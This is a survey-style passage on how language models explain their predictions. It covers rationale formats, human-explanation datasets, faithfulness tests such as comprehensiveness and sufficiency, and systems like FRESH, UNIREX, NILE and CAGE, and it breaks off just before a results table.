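# Explanations That Accompany Language Model Predictions: Readability, Accuracy and Faithfulness

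## What a rationale is and what is asked of it

A rationale is the reason a language model gives for one of its predictions. A language model is a neural network that takes in and produces text, and it computes its answers using millions or billions of numerical weights that no reader can follow directly. Researchers have therefore built models that return an answer along with the input words that mattered, a written sentence, a set of concepts, or a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer (a chain of thought). Most of the literature uses "rationale" and "explanation" interchangeably. Developers want rationales to help them find bugs and bias, and users want them to help decide whether to rely on an answer.

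Much of the early work uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For the premise "People walk through a store" and the hypothesis "Passengers in a car driving down the street", the correct label is contradiction. *MPII* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair to compare four ways of showing the reason for the label.

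### One reason in four forms

A heatmap scores every input word and colours it by its score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the scores as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of word i. A reader can quickly see which words score highest, perhaps "store" and "car", but not how they relate to each other. A word alignment partly shows this by scoring pairs of words, with a number aᵢⱼ for the joint effect of words i and j. It can link "store" to "car", but the reader still has to work out that being in a store rules out being in a car.

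The third form, a bare list of words ("Passengers, through, walk, down, car"), is the poorest of the four. "Store" is missing, "through" and "down" add little, and nothing connects the words. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that systems producing such lists tend to output common words like "people" and "dog".

Their fourth form is a sentence, "People cannot walk while driving down the street". They consider sentences the best form for human readers, but they base this on intuition, not on a test with readers. The sentence is the easiest form to understand, though it is slightly inaccurate because passengers do not drive, and it omits the store.

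*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and divides the explanations into three types. Highlights, or extractive rationales, are words, phrases or sentences selected from the input. Free-text rationales are new sentences and can include facts that are not in the input. Structured explanations fall between the two. They are written under some constraint, such as having to form a chain of facts that leads to the answer.

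Some tasks almost require a rationale written in free text rather than one selected from the input. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but no selection of words from the sentence contains that reason.

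### Accuracy, use to people and faithfulness

The first demand on a system that explains itself is task accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.

The second is usefulness to people, which covers several distinct properties. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems, and researchers often measure it by comparing the rationale with one that a person wrote or marked. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. Human utility is whether seeing the rationale helps a person do the task correctly. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can be plausible and legible but make the reader more likely to get the task wrong than if they had seen no argument.

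The third demand is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately a rationale reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that people cannot judge this by reading the rationale, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the rationale. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and assumes the model relied on that reason. They also think no method can meet a yes-or-no standard, because every rationale simplifies the model's computation and some input will always reveal a difference between the two. They find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs.

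Narang and colleagues warned that their own model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the size and architecture of language models make the tension between plausibility and faithfulness worse than in simpler models.

A system can meet any two of the three requirements and miss the third, as an invented example shows. Suppose an NLI model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "driving", bases its other answers on similar single words, and happens to be right on nearly every test pair.

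- Attach a second component that reads both sentences and writes "Someone inside a store is not inside a moving car". The answers are accurate and the sentence helps a reader check them. It is unfaithful, because the store played no part in the answer.
- Replace that sentence with "The hypothesis contains 'driving'". The system is now accurate and faithful, but the rationale is no help to a person trying to decide whether the two sentences conflict. (A developer hunting for bugs would be delighted with it. Utility depends on whose task one has in mind.)
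- Discard the model and use a rule instead: two sentences contradict each other if they name different places. The system prints the rule and the two places. This is faithful and easy to check, but the rule fails on pairs that name no place, and it treats "shop" and "store" as a conflict.

The single-word habit is plausible. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict NLI labels from the hypothesis alone, and it got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. When they trained the same kind of network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, its output scored only 6.83 out of 100 for correctness, counting partial credit. They conclude that shortcuts yield correct labels far more easily than correct explanations. That seems right for a model that never sees the premise, but a model that sees both sentences could still take its label from the shortcut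 and write its explanation from the full pair, like the first system in the list above.

An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, but none of the heatmaps would show what the model relied on.

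### Where the rationale sits

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, write I for the input, O for the output label and R for the rationale. Four arrangements recur throughout the field:

- I→O, the label-only model: the two sentences go in and "contradiction" comes out.
- I→OR, the self-rationalizing model: the two sentences go in, and "contradiction" comes out together with "People cannot walk while driving down the street".
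- I→R; R→O, the pipeline: one model turns the two sentences into "People cannot walk while driving down the street", and a second model, which sees only that sentence, answers "contradiction".
- IR→O, the pipeline's second stage with the input restored: the model receives the two sentences and the rationale, and answers "contradiction".

The differences matter most for faithfulness. Narang and colleagues built a self-rationalizing model with a very simple recipe. They put the word "explain" before the input and trained the model to produce the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. Such a model generates text one piece at a time, so the probability of its output factors as

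p(label, rationale | input) = p(label | input) × p(rationale | input, label).

When a model writes its rationale after its label, the rationale cannot have produced the label, although the same internal computation may contribute to both. A chain of thought reverses the order, so the joint probability is p(rationale | input) × p(label | input, rationale). The rationale can then influence the label, but this order doesn't guarantee that it does.

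A pipeline offers a firmer guarantee because its second model receives only the rationale as input. The guarantee doesn't cover the first model, though. As Wiegreffe and colleagues observe, that model must implicitly predict a label before it can generate a rationale for it, and nothing explains that prediction.

The pipeline also needs rationales that are enough on their own to determine the label, and many are not. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A model given only this rationale cannot determine whether the label should be entailment or contradiction.

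Giving the model the input again, along with the rationale (IR→O), removes both the ambiguity and the guarantee, because the model can now ignore the rationale. The accuracy of IR→O minus that of I→O can also be used to estimate how much a rationale adds to the input.

### The two datasets behind the early work

To train a model to write rationales, researchers first needed rationales written by people. Most early results rely on two collections of these, which differ greatly in size and in how carefully they were made.

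Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI by adding explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). It has about 549,000 training pairs with one explanation each, and nearly 20,000 validation and test pairs with three each. Crowdworkers saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense on their own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Self-contained explanations help in pipelines where the second model sees only the explanation.

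To control quality, the team searched for uninformative templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. In a hand-graded sample of 1,000, the final error rate was 9.62%. The rate was highest for entailment, at 19.55%, because workers often gave only one of several required reasons or repeated the premise.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) presents the other collection, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), which adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Version 1.0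 has 7,610 training questions with three options each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five. Only one person explained each question.

Version 1.11 is very noisy. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions, probably the work of a single annotator. Narang and colleagues found "health complications" given as the reason for filling a printer with ink.

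In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 explanations in the development set of version 1.11 by hand, according to whether each one supplies background knowledge and whether it gives away the answer.

| | Gives away the answer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies background knowledge | 6.72% | 4.83% |
| Supplies none | 44.80% | 43.65% |

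So about 88% supply no background knowledge. One entry in the bottom right cell reads, in full, "This word is most relevant". A model that imitates this set closely learns to write poor explanations, so a high similarity score against it is little evidence of good ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues found version 1.0 free of these problems and therefore report results on it as well.

A later dataset, ECQA, has new explanations for the same questions. According to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), ECQA's creators collected a sentence for every answer option and combined them into one explanation. When Sun and colleagues showed raters 120 questions with both versions, the raters found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. But ECQA explanations always begin with the correct option, so a model can infer the answer from the order of the sentences.

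### Explaining a model and giving evidence for an answer

The crowdworkers behind both datasets knew the correct answer before they started writing. They explained why that answer is right, without reference to any model's behaviour. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations from evidence, which this practice tends to blur together. An explanation accounts for why a particular model gave its answer, and there is no ground truth to compare it with. Evidence is information that lets a person verify the answer quickly. It is a property of the task, so people can mark it and researchers can score a system against their marks.

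Their example is the film review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". The word "horror" can push a model towards a negative prediction, because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres. An expert would call this review negative because it says the film lacks cohesion, not because it contains the word "horror".

The store and car example shows the same distinction. For the single-word model above, the explanation is the word "driving", and the evidence is that nobody walks through a store while riding in a car. A grader using human annotations would accept the evidence and reject the explanation, even though the explanation correctly identifies why the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human ratings or correct labels to test faithfulness. Explanations also have to cover the model's mistakes, and the true reason for a mistake will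 often look like a bad reason.

Many users may want evidence in any case. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers assess a language model's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty score. Participants in every group named the documents as the most useful source, whether the model was right or wrong. Those with written explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

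The layout probably contributed to this, because the documents were one click away in the same window. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

The demands also differ in how easily a developer can train for them. Correct labels are plentiful, and there are hundreds of thousands of human-written rationales. Measuring how useful rationales are to people requires experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can supply labelled examples of faithfulness, so a model can become more accurate and more convincing without its rationales reflecting its computation any better. When do accuracy, usefulness to people and faithfulness conflict, and can one method serve all three?

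## Selecting the input words that justify a prediction

In a select-then-predict system, one network, the selector, marks some of the input words as the rationale, and a second network, the predictor, answers from those words alone. This is the pipeline I→R; R→O with copied words in place of written sentences. As with any pipeline, the guarantee of faithfulness covers only the predictor, and securing it often lowers accuracy.

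*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design using reviews from a beer website where users rate look, smell, palate and taste separately. If the system predicts five stars for look, it should return a phrase from the review such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

### Training the selector and the predictor together

Lei and colleagues trained on reviews and ratings only, with no marked words. Training repeats four steps:

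1. The selector reads the whole review x and computes, for each word, a probability of keeping it.
2. It samples a selection z from these probabilities, where zₜ is 1 if it keeps word t and 0 if it drops it.
3. The predictor reads the kept words and outputs a rating.
4. A cost function scores the result, and both networks adjust their weights to lower the cost.

The cost is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

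where enc(z, x) is the predicted rating and y is the user's rating. The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which penalizes scattered selections. In the beer experiments λ₂ was twice λ₁. Keeping the six-word phrase above in one piece, in the middle of a review, therefore costs 6λ₁ for the words and 4λ₁ for the two switches, or 10λ₁. Six isolated words would cost 30λ₁.

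The test set had 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it describes. Of the words the system kept for look, 96% came from sentences about look. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A network that ranks words by attention, the weight it gives each word when combining them, scored 81% for look, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. The test is lenient, because any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even "a". Lei and colleagues also trained on subsets of reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated, because otherwise praise for the smell would help to predict the rating for look.

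The training is unstable, partly because each word is either in or out, so ordinary gradient descent cannot pass through the selection. An average review has about 145 words and so 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to sum over. Lei and colleagues sample a few and rely on the identity

∇E[cost] = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

which shifts probability from costly selections to cheap ones. The resulting signal is noisy, since it reflects the cost of the selection as a whole and gives no credit to individual words. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, ran the method with five random seeds on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. The selector also tended to collapse into keeping either the whole text or nothing.

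The two networks can also settle on uninformative words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, give the example of a beer review that is negative about aroma. The human annotator marked "stale cereal grains dominate", but the trained selector marked only a hyphen, and the predictor still correctly answered "negative". This can happen if the selector, early in training, happens to pick hyphens more often from negative reviews. The predictor then learns that a hyphen means "negative", so picking hyphens from negative reviews minimizes the cost function above, because the selector needs only one word and two switches to get a correct answer.

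Liu, Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage of select-then-predict that unselected text is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. This guarantee covers only the predictor, and unselected text can still affect the prediction through the selector. In the hyphen case, the selector must have used the rest of the review to classify it as negative and then encoded that label in its selection, so the prediction depended entirely on the unselected words.

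A predictor that relies on such a code does badly when given the full text. Several earlier methods address this by adding a third network, for instance one that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, so that the selector learns to include all the useful ones. These extra networks are trained alongside the other two and can develop the same fault. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead train a classifier on full texts beforehand, freeze it, and require that it also predict the correct label from the selected words. Because this classifier was trained separately, it should not treat a hyphen as meaning "negative". The change raised the overlap with human-marked words by up to 8.6% in F1 over the best earlier method.

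### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, trains its models separately rather than jointly. They first train a support model on full texts and use it only to score each word's importance, by attention weights or gradients (how strongly a small change to the word would change the output). An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed share of the text. Finally, they train a new predictor that receives only the extracts.

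The loss of accuracy varies with the text. On full film reviews, which average 728 words, the best version of FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94 using 30% of the text, against 0.95 for a model given the full text. SST sentences average 17 words, so keeping 20% leaves three or four words, and F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The best jointly trained version of Lei and colleagues' method scored 0.87 and 0.74 on the same two datasets. It scored slightly higher than FRESH on only one of the five datasets, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

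Jain and colleagues call the method faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the extract. They acknowledge, however, that it does not readily show why the extractor chose those words or how the predictor used them. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the support model either. Training the extractor and predictor separately removes the incentive to signal the answer through the choice of words, since the extractor isn't rewarded for helping the predictor. But the support model still reads the full text, so information from anywhere in it can influence which words the extractor selects.

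Jain and colleagues also asked people to make the predictions themselves, on 100 documents per task. People judged 92% of film reviews correctly from the unbroken spans that FRESH chose, 84% from random spans of the same length, and 99% from human-marked text. When they checked an answer against a passage, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's spans, 65% with random spans and 87% with human-marked text. The predictor's F1 on this second task was 0.67, so people given FRESH's spans did about as well as the predictor, but only slightly better than people given random spans.

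### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

When a model reads the full input, its rationale is no longer faithful by construction and researchers have to test it. The two most common tests delete words. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives, on the full input x, to the label it predicted. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the input with the rationale removed. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

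sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the model depended heavily on these words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the words nearly suffice for the prediction. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Researchers usually average both scores over rationales of several lengths, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

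A rationale can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it, and vice versa. If two sentences in a review condemn a film and the rationale contains only one, that sentence may suffice for the prediction, but deleting it changes little because the other remains. In "not good", deleting "not" may reverse the prediction, but "not" alone provides little evidence for the original one.

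Select-then-predict systems automatically have a sufficiency of exactly zero, since the predictor's input is the rationale, but nothing guarantees their comprehensiveness. Even good scores on both tests would not reveal that a predictor looks only for hyphens, because it is just as confident when it sees a hyphen alone and changes its answer when all the hyphens are removed. Both tests also remove words from the text, so unless the model was trained on such text, some of the change in probability may come from the unfamiliar input.

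### One loss for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

*UNIREX* (Chan and colleagues, 2021) turns these tests into training goals. The task model reads the full input, as a normal classifier does, and a learned extractor scores the words and keeps the top k%. The training loss is

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

where the α's are weights that the developer sets. L_task is the usual classification loss. L_plaus penalizes the extractor for disagreeing with words that people marked. The other two compare classification losses on the full and the reduced inputs. Writing CE for the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label,

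L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + m

and L_suff has the same form, with CE(r) − CE(x) inside. The margin m stops the model from earning unlimited credit for being wrong without the rationale. In the example above, assuming the predicted label is correct, CE(x) is 0.11 and CE(x∖r) is 1.05. With a margin of 1, L_comp is about 0.06, and it reaches zero once the probability without the rationale drops to 0.33.

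Picking the top k% of words is again an all-or-nothing step, so the faithfulness losses cannot train the extractor through it. They train the task model instead. The rationale becomes more faithful because the task model learns to depend on the words the extractor picked, while the extractor learns from the human marks. The extractor and task model are separate networks in the Dual LM design. In the Shared LM design, they share an encoder, the part that turns text into internal representations, so all the losses influence both.

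The results below are for SST and for CommonsenseQA questions with the CoS-E highlights. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures agreement with the words humans marked and is 100 when the extractor ranks every marked word above every unmarked one. The standard model's rationales come from integrated gradients, a method that scores words after training.

| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC | Accuracy |
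|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Standard model | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 | 93.8% |
| SST | FRESH | 0.219 | 0.000 | 42.1 | 78.8% |
| SST | UNIREX, separate | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8% |
| SST | UNIREX, shared | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7% |
| CoS-E | Standard model | 0.216 | 0.378 | 40.1 | 63.6% |
| CoS-E | FRESH | 0.037 | 0.000 | 32.4 | 24.8% |
| CoS-E | UNIREX, separate | 0.293 | 0.321 | 76.4 | 62.5% |
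| CoS-E | UNIREX, shared | 0.390 | 0.424 | 75.1 | 62.1% |

FRESH's accuracy on CoS-E is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. UNIREX keeps almost all of the standard model's accuracy, as expected, since its task model receives the whole input. UNIREX's high AUPRC comes from training on the human marks. When Chan and colleagues trained FRESH's extractor on them too, its AUPRC on SST rose to 84.4, but its accuracy stayed at 79%. UNIREX still reached an AUPRC of about 75 on SST when only 0.5% of the training examples had marks.

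The headline gain, an average of 32.9% over the strongest baselines on five datasets, is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues give the worst method in the comparison 0 and the best 1 on each measure, then average across accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison, and the gap between the best and worst is always 1 on each measure, however small the raw difference. The raw numbers in the table are a better guide.

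One control experiment trained the SST task model to be faithful to the words that people had *not* marked. Comprehensiveness was 0.242, twice the standard model's, although sufficiency was worse at 0.357, and accuracy was still 93.5%. So training can make a model rely on words that people consider irrelevant with little loss of accuracy. A high comprehensiveness score after such training doesn't show how an ordinary classifier reaches its answers, because it measures only the new model.

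*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) keeps nearly the same loss but backpropagates it to the extractor. It compares the current top-k% selection with the one that would result from nudging the word scores along the gradient, and uses the difference in place of the derivative that the selection step lacks. REFER beat earlier methods on the same kind of composite score, by 11% on e-SNLI and 3% on CoS-E.

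### What plausibility costs in accuracy

UNIREX fixes the weight on plausibility in advance. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, vary it and plot what happens. They minimize

w₁ · (classification loss) + w₂ · (rationale loss), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rationale loss is low when the classifier's score for the correct class is higher on the human-marked words than on random words from the same text. A separate tool, LIME, then explains the trained classifier by deleting words at random and fitting a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. Because LIME is not trained on the human marks, a more plausible explanation must come from a change in the classifier.

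For each classifier and dataset, they trained models at many weightings and picked one that balanced the two goals well. The table gives the change in accuracy and then in AUPRC, both in percentage points, relative to training on the classification loss alone.

| Classifier | Hate speech | Film reviews | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 / +1.11 | −0.28 / +0.50 | +0.09 / +1.32 |
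| BERT-Mini | −0.84 / +2.46 | +0.28 / +0.39 | +0.37 / +0.64 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | −9.35 / +6.96 | +0.56 / +0.85 | +0.24 / +0.40 |

On hate speech, making explanations more plausible lowered accuracy with every classifier, and by a lot with the simplest one. Across all nine cases, though, accuracy rose slightly in five. Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off must exist, because with a fixed architecture no model can move towards the human marks without leaving the optimum for classification. That is true of the loss on the training data, but accuracy on new texts need not fall, and their results suggest that it often doesn't, at least for small changes. When w₁ approaches zero, both accuracy and explanation quality deteriorate.

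Two features of the set-up limit how far these results generalize. The researchers picked the models by hand from plots of test results, which makes the outcome look better than it should. For the two neural classifiers, they trained only the final layer at each weighting, which limited how much accuracy and plausibility could change.

Resck and colleagues also answer an ethical objection from later work by Jacovi and Goldberg that developers should not pursue plausibility because it amounts to training an explainer to persuade. Resck and colleagues reply that they change how the classifier decides and leave the explainer alone. The reply is fair if the explainer is faithful, which they assume but do not prove.

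### Fitting the rationale to the classifier

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) presents a newer method that aims to avoid the loss of accuracy by never training the classifier on selected words. A single model reads the full text and returns a label and, for every class, a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each word. A mask value of 0.7 mixes 70% of the word's internal representation with 30% of a meaningless filler, so selection is gradual and gradients pass through without sampling.

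During training, the same model also receives two altered versions of the text. One keeps only the parts that the mask marks as important, and the model should still predict the correct class from it. The other removes those parts, and the probability of that class should fall below a small threshold. These two passes train only the masks, and the classifier is trained only on the unaltered text. The rationale therefore has to fit the model, whereas UNIREX's faithfulness losses change the model to fit the rationale. The classifier also can't learn a hyphen code, so training doesn't reward the masks for producing one.

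On film reviews, the model reached an F1 of 0.975, against 0.965 for a standard classifier and 0.930 for the two-network design of Lei and colleagues. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small lead over the standard classifier to variation between training runs. Comprehensiveness was 0.851, against 0.210 for the two-network design. AUPRC (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.567 without human marks in training, against 0.670 for a model trained on them. On abstracts from invasion biology, a harder task with ten possible labels, F1 again matched the standard classifier (0.777 against 0.776), but sufficiency was 0.088, worse than for several other methods.

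The comprehensiveness scores deserve somewhat less weight because the masks are trained to meet almost exactly the same criteria later used to evaluate them. Brinner and Zarrieß make the same point about a rival method that also scores well. The accuracy result doesn't have this problem, and it is the stronger evidence that a classifier can supply word rationales without getting worse at its task, although it takes longer to train.

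### Asking a language model to pick the words

Users of current language models rarely train a selector. They ask the model which words mattered. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, test how well this works. The latest version of their study covers four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each model classified a text and, if it was right, picked the words that justified the answer. (For claims about the climate, it picked the words first.)

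Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the selected words and those marked by humans, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On short English film-review sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles that the models had to check for signs of forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, and was higher for signs with obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime, than for vague ones like abuse of vulnerability. On the climate claims it was only 0.12 to 0.24, partly because the human annotators often disagreed too, with a kappa of just 0.36 among themselves.

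To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Masking the models' own choices caused a steeper early drop than masking words chosen by people or by two gradient-based scoring methods. The gradient-based methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, and to source labels like "Reuters" in news articles.

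This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the models' rationales over the gradient-based methods. Brandl and Eberle masked the words in human and model rationales in whichever order lowered the probability fastest, but for the gradient-based methods they followed each method's own ranking. When they masked the models' words in random order, the effect was much weaker. So a model's selection tends to include some words that matter a lot to its answer, but doesn't show which ones. The test also leaves out wrong answers, which users most need explained.

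### What selected words leave out

Even a perfect selector can only return words from the input. It can mark "store" and "car", but it cannot add background knowledge, and Ghasemi Madani and Minervini note that extractive rationales may also leave out how the selected words are related. A written sentence can supply both the knowledge and the relationship, though it often fails the test of sufficiency. Some later systems combine selected words with concepts to provide the missing information.

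One of Brandl and Eberle's climate examples has the same problem in a realistic setting. The claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, and one piece of retrieved evidence mentions bears but not polar bears. An annotator who uses this evidence has to assume that it is about polar bears. They can mark the word "bears", but the mark looks the same whether the assumption is right or wrong.

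## Writing a rationale with the answer, and what it costs in accuracy

A model that writes its rationales as sentences has to learn both to write and to classify. Its developers must also choose whether the label or the rationale comes first, and whether the component that picks the label still receives the input. Four early systems made these choices differently, and their accuracy ranged from nearly nine points above to more than seven points below that of similar models that only output a label.

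### Label first or explanation first

Camburu and colleagues built a label-first version and an explanation-first version from the same parts. An encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into vectors. In the label-first version, a classifier picks a label from these vectors, and a decoder then writes the explanation word by word, starting from the vectors and the label. In the explanation-first version, the decoder gets no label, and a separately trained network picks one from the explanation alone.

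The order of the label and explanation determines which errors can spread. If the label-first classifier wrongly answers "neutral" for the store and car pair, the decoder will generate an explanation for "neutral". In this version, learning to explain can affect accuracy only during training, when both tasks adjust the same encoder. In the explanation-first version, a bad explanation can cause a wrong label.

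Averaged over five training runs, the label-first version got 83.96% of test labels right, against 84.01% for the same network without explanations. The explanation-first version got 81.59%, or 81.71% when its decoder could look back at individual input words, but its explanations were better. Among the first 100 test examples, counting only those the model labeled correctly, the team graded 49.8% of its explanations as correct without the look-back and 64.27% with it, against 34.68% for the label-first version. Part of that gap may come from model selection, because the team chose the label-first version for its label accuracy and the explanation-first version for its explanation text.

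Camburu and colleagues argue that when the explanation-first version gets a label right, people have more grounds to trust that it did so for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagree in *NILE*, arguing that the decoder still has to infer the label first, and that people phrase their explanations differently for different labels. An explanation of the form "one cannot do X and Y at the same time" points to contradiction whatever X and Y are. The second network may therefore only need to recognise the phrasing, which would convey the label as the hyphen did in the beer reviews. Camburu and colleagues found that a network could identify the label from a human explanation alone 96.83% of the time. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, since a good explanation should also reveal the label through its content.

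### NILE: an explanation for every label

NILE, Kumar and Talukdar's own system, removes the need to guess the label before explaining it:

1. Three copies of the language model GPT-2, each trained on explanations for one label, write a case for entailment, a case for contradiction and a case for neutral.
2. A second model, RoBERTa, reads the two sentences together with these explanations and scores each label.
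3. The label with the highest score becomes the answer, and the explanation written for it becomes the rationale.

The entailment copy has to generate an explanation for entailment even when the result is absurd. Kumar and Talukdar give the example "A dog is a cat". One version of the scorer can treat such an explanation as evidence for contradiction.

On the SNLI test set, NILE's two main versions scored 90.73% and 90.91%, against 91.49% for a label-only RoBERTa. When the scorer received only the explanations, accuracy ranged from 84.13% to 88.11%, depending on how it combined them. The gap between NILE and the label-only model was larger on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset that none of these models had trained on. There the label-only model scored 79.29% and NILE about 72.9%.

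NILE's design makes it easy to check whether its explanations affect its predictions. Kumar and Talukdar swapped each explanation for a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair. The accuracy of an early version fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%, so it had probably been using each explanation's style to identify the label under consideration and then judging the sentences directly. They retrained the scorer to prefer matching explanations over random ones of the same type, and accuracy on swapped explanations dropped to 35.3% and 31.6%, close to guessing among three labels. They acknowledge that they had trained against this specific shortcut and that others may remain.

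### CAGE: an explanation as extra input

Rajani and colleagues cared more about getting the answer right. In their system, CAGE, the language model GPT receives a question and its answer options, followed by the words "commonsense says", and generates an explanation. A second model, BERT, then receives the question, the explanation and each option, and picks an answer. In the notation used earlier, this is I→R; IR→O, so BERT's answer need not depend on the explanation.

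On version 1.0 of CommonsenseQA, CAGE raised BERT's accuracy on the development set from 63.8% to 72.6%. On version 1.11, it lowered test accuracy from 56.7% to 55.7%. BERT sometimes failed to use GPT's explanation. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT generated an explanation stating that a dresser drawer was the only place, but BERT selected a different option.

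When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, the model's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% that BERT reached without explanations.

The gain on version 1.0 has at least two possible sources. Spelling out a reason may help, but CAGE also combines two pretrained models, and GPT may supply information that BERT lacks. A smaller gain appeared without GPT. BERT trained with human explanations, but given none at test time, scored 65.5% on version 1.0 and 58.2% on version 1.11, slightly better than BERT alone on both versions.

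Rajani and colleagues also tried the reverse order, giving GPT the chosen answer and having it continue after "because". Both methods often produced identical explanations or ones that differed only in word order. With either method, people shown an explanation without its question could guess the answer 42% of the time.

### WT5: one model for both

WT5, by Narang and colleagues, uses the label-first method described earlier, with one pretrained model (T5) generating both the label and the explanation. Developers can train it on a mix of examples with and without explanations.

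The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on e-SNLI, where the previous best was 91.6%, and 82.7% on CoS-E, where the previous best was 83.7%. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, its F1 was 86.6, against 87.6 for the same pretrained model without explanations. At this size, generating explanations seems to lower scores by about a point at most, although the comparisons use published scores rather than label-only models trained alongside.

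### The cost measured within one model

The four systems differ in pretrained model and dataset as well as order. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed most of these differences by building every arrangement from T5-Base, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters. The table gives label accuracy in per cent.

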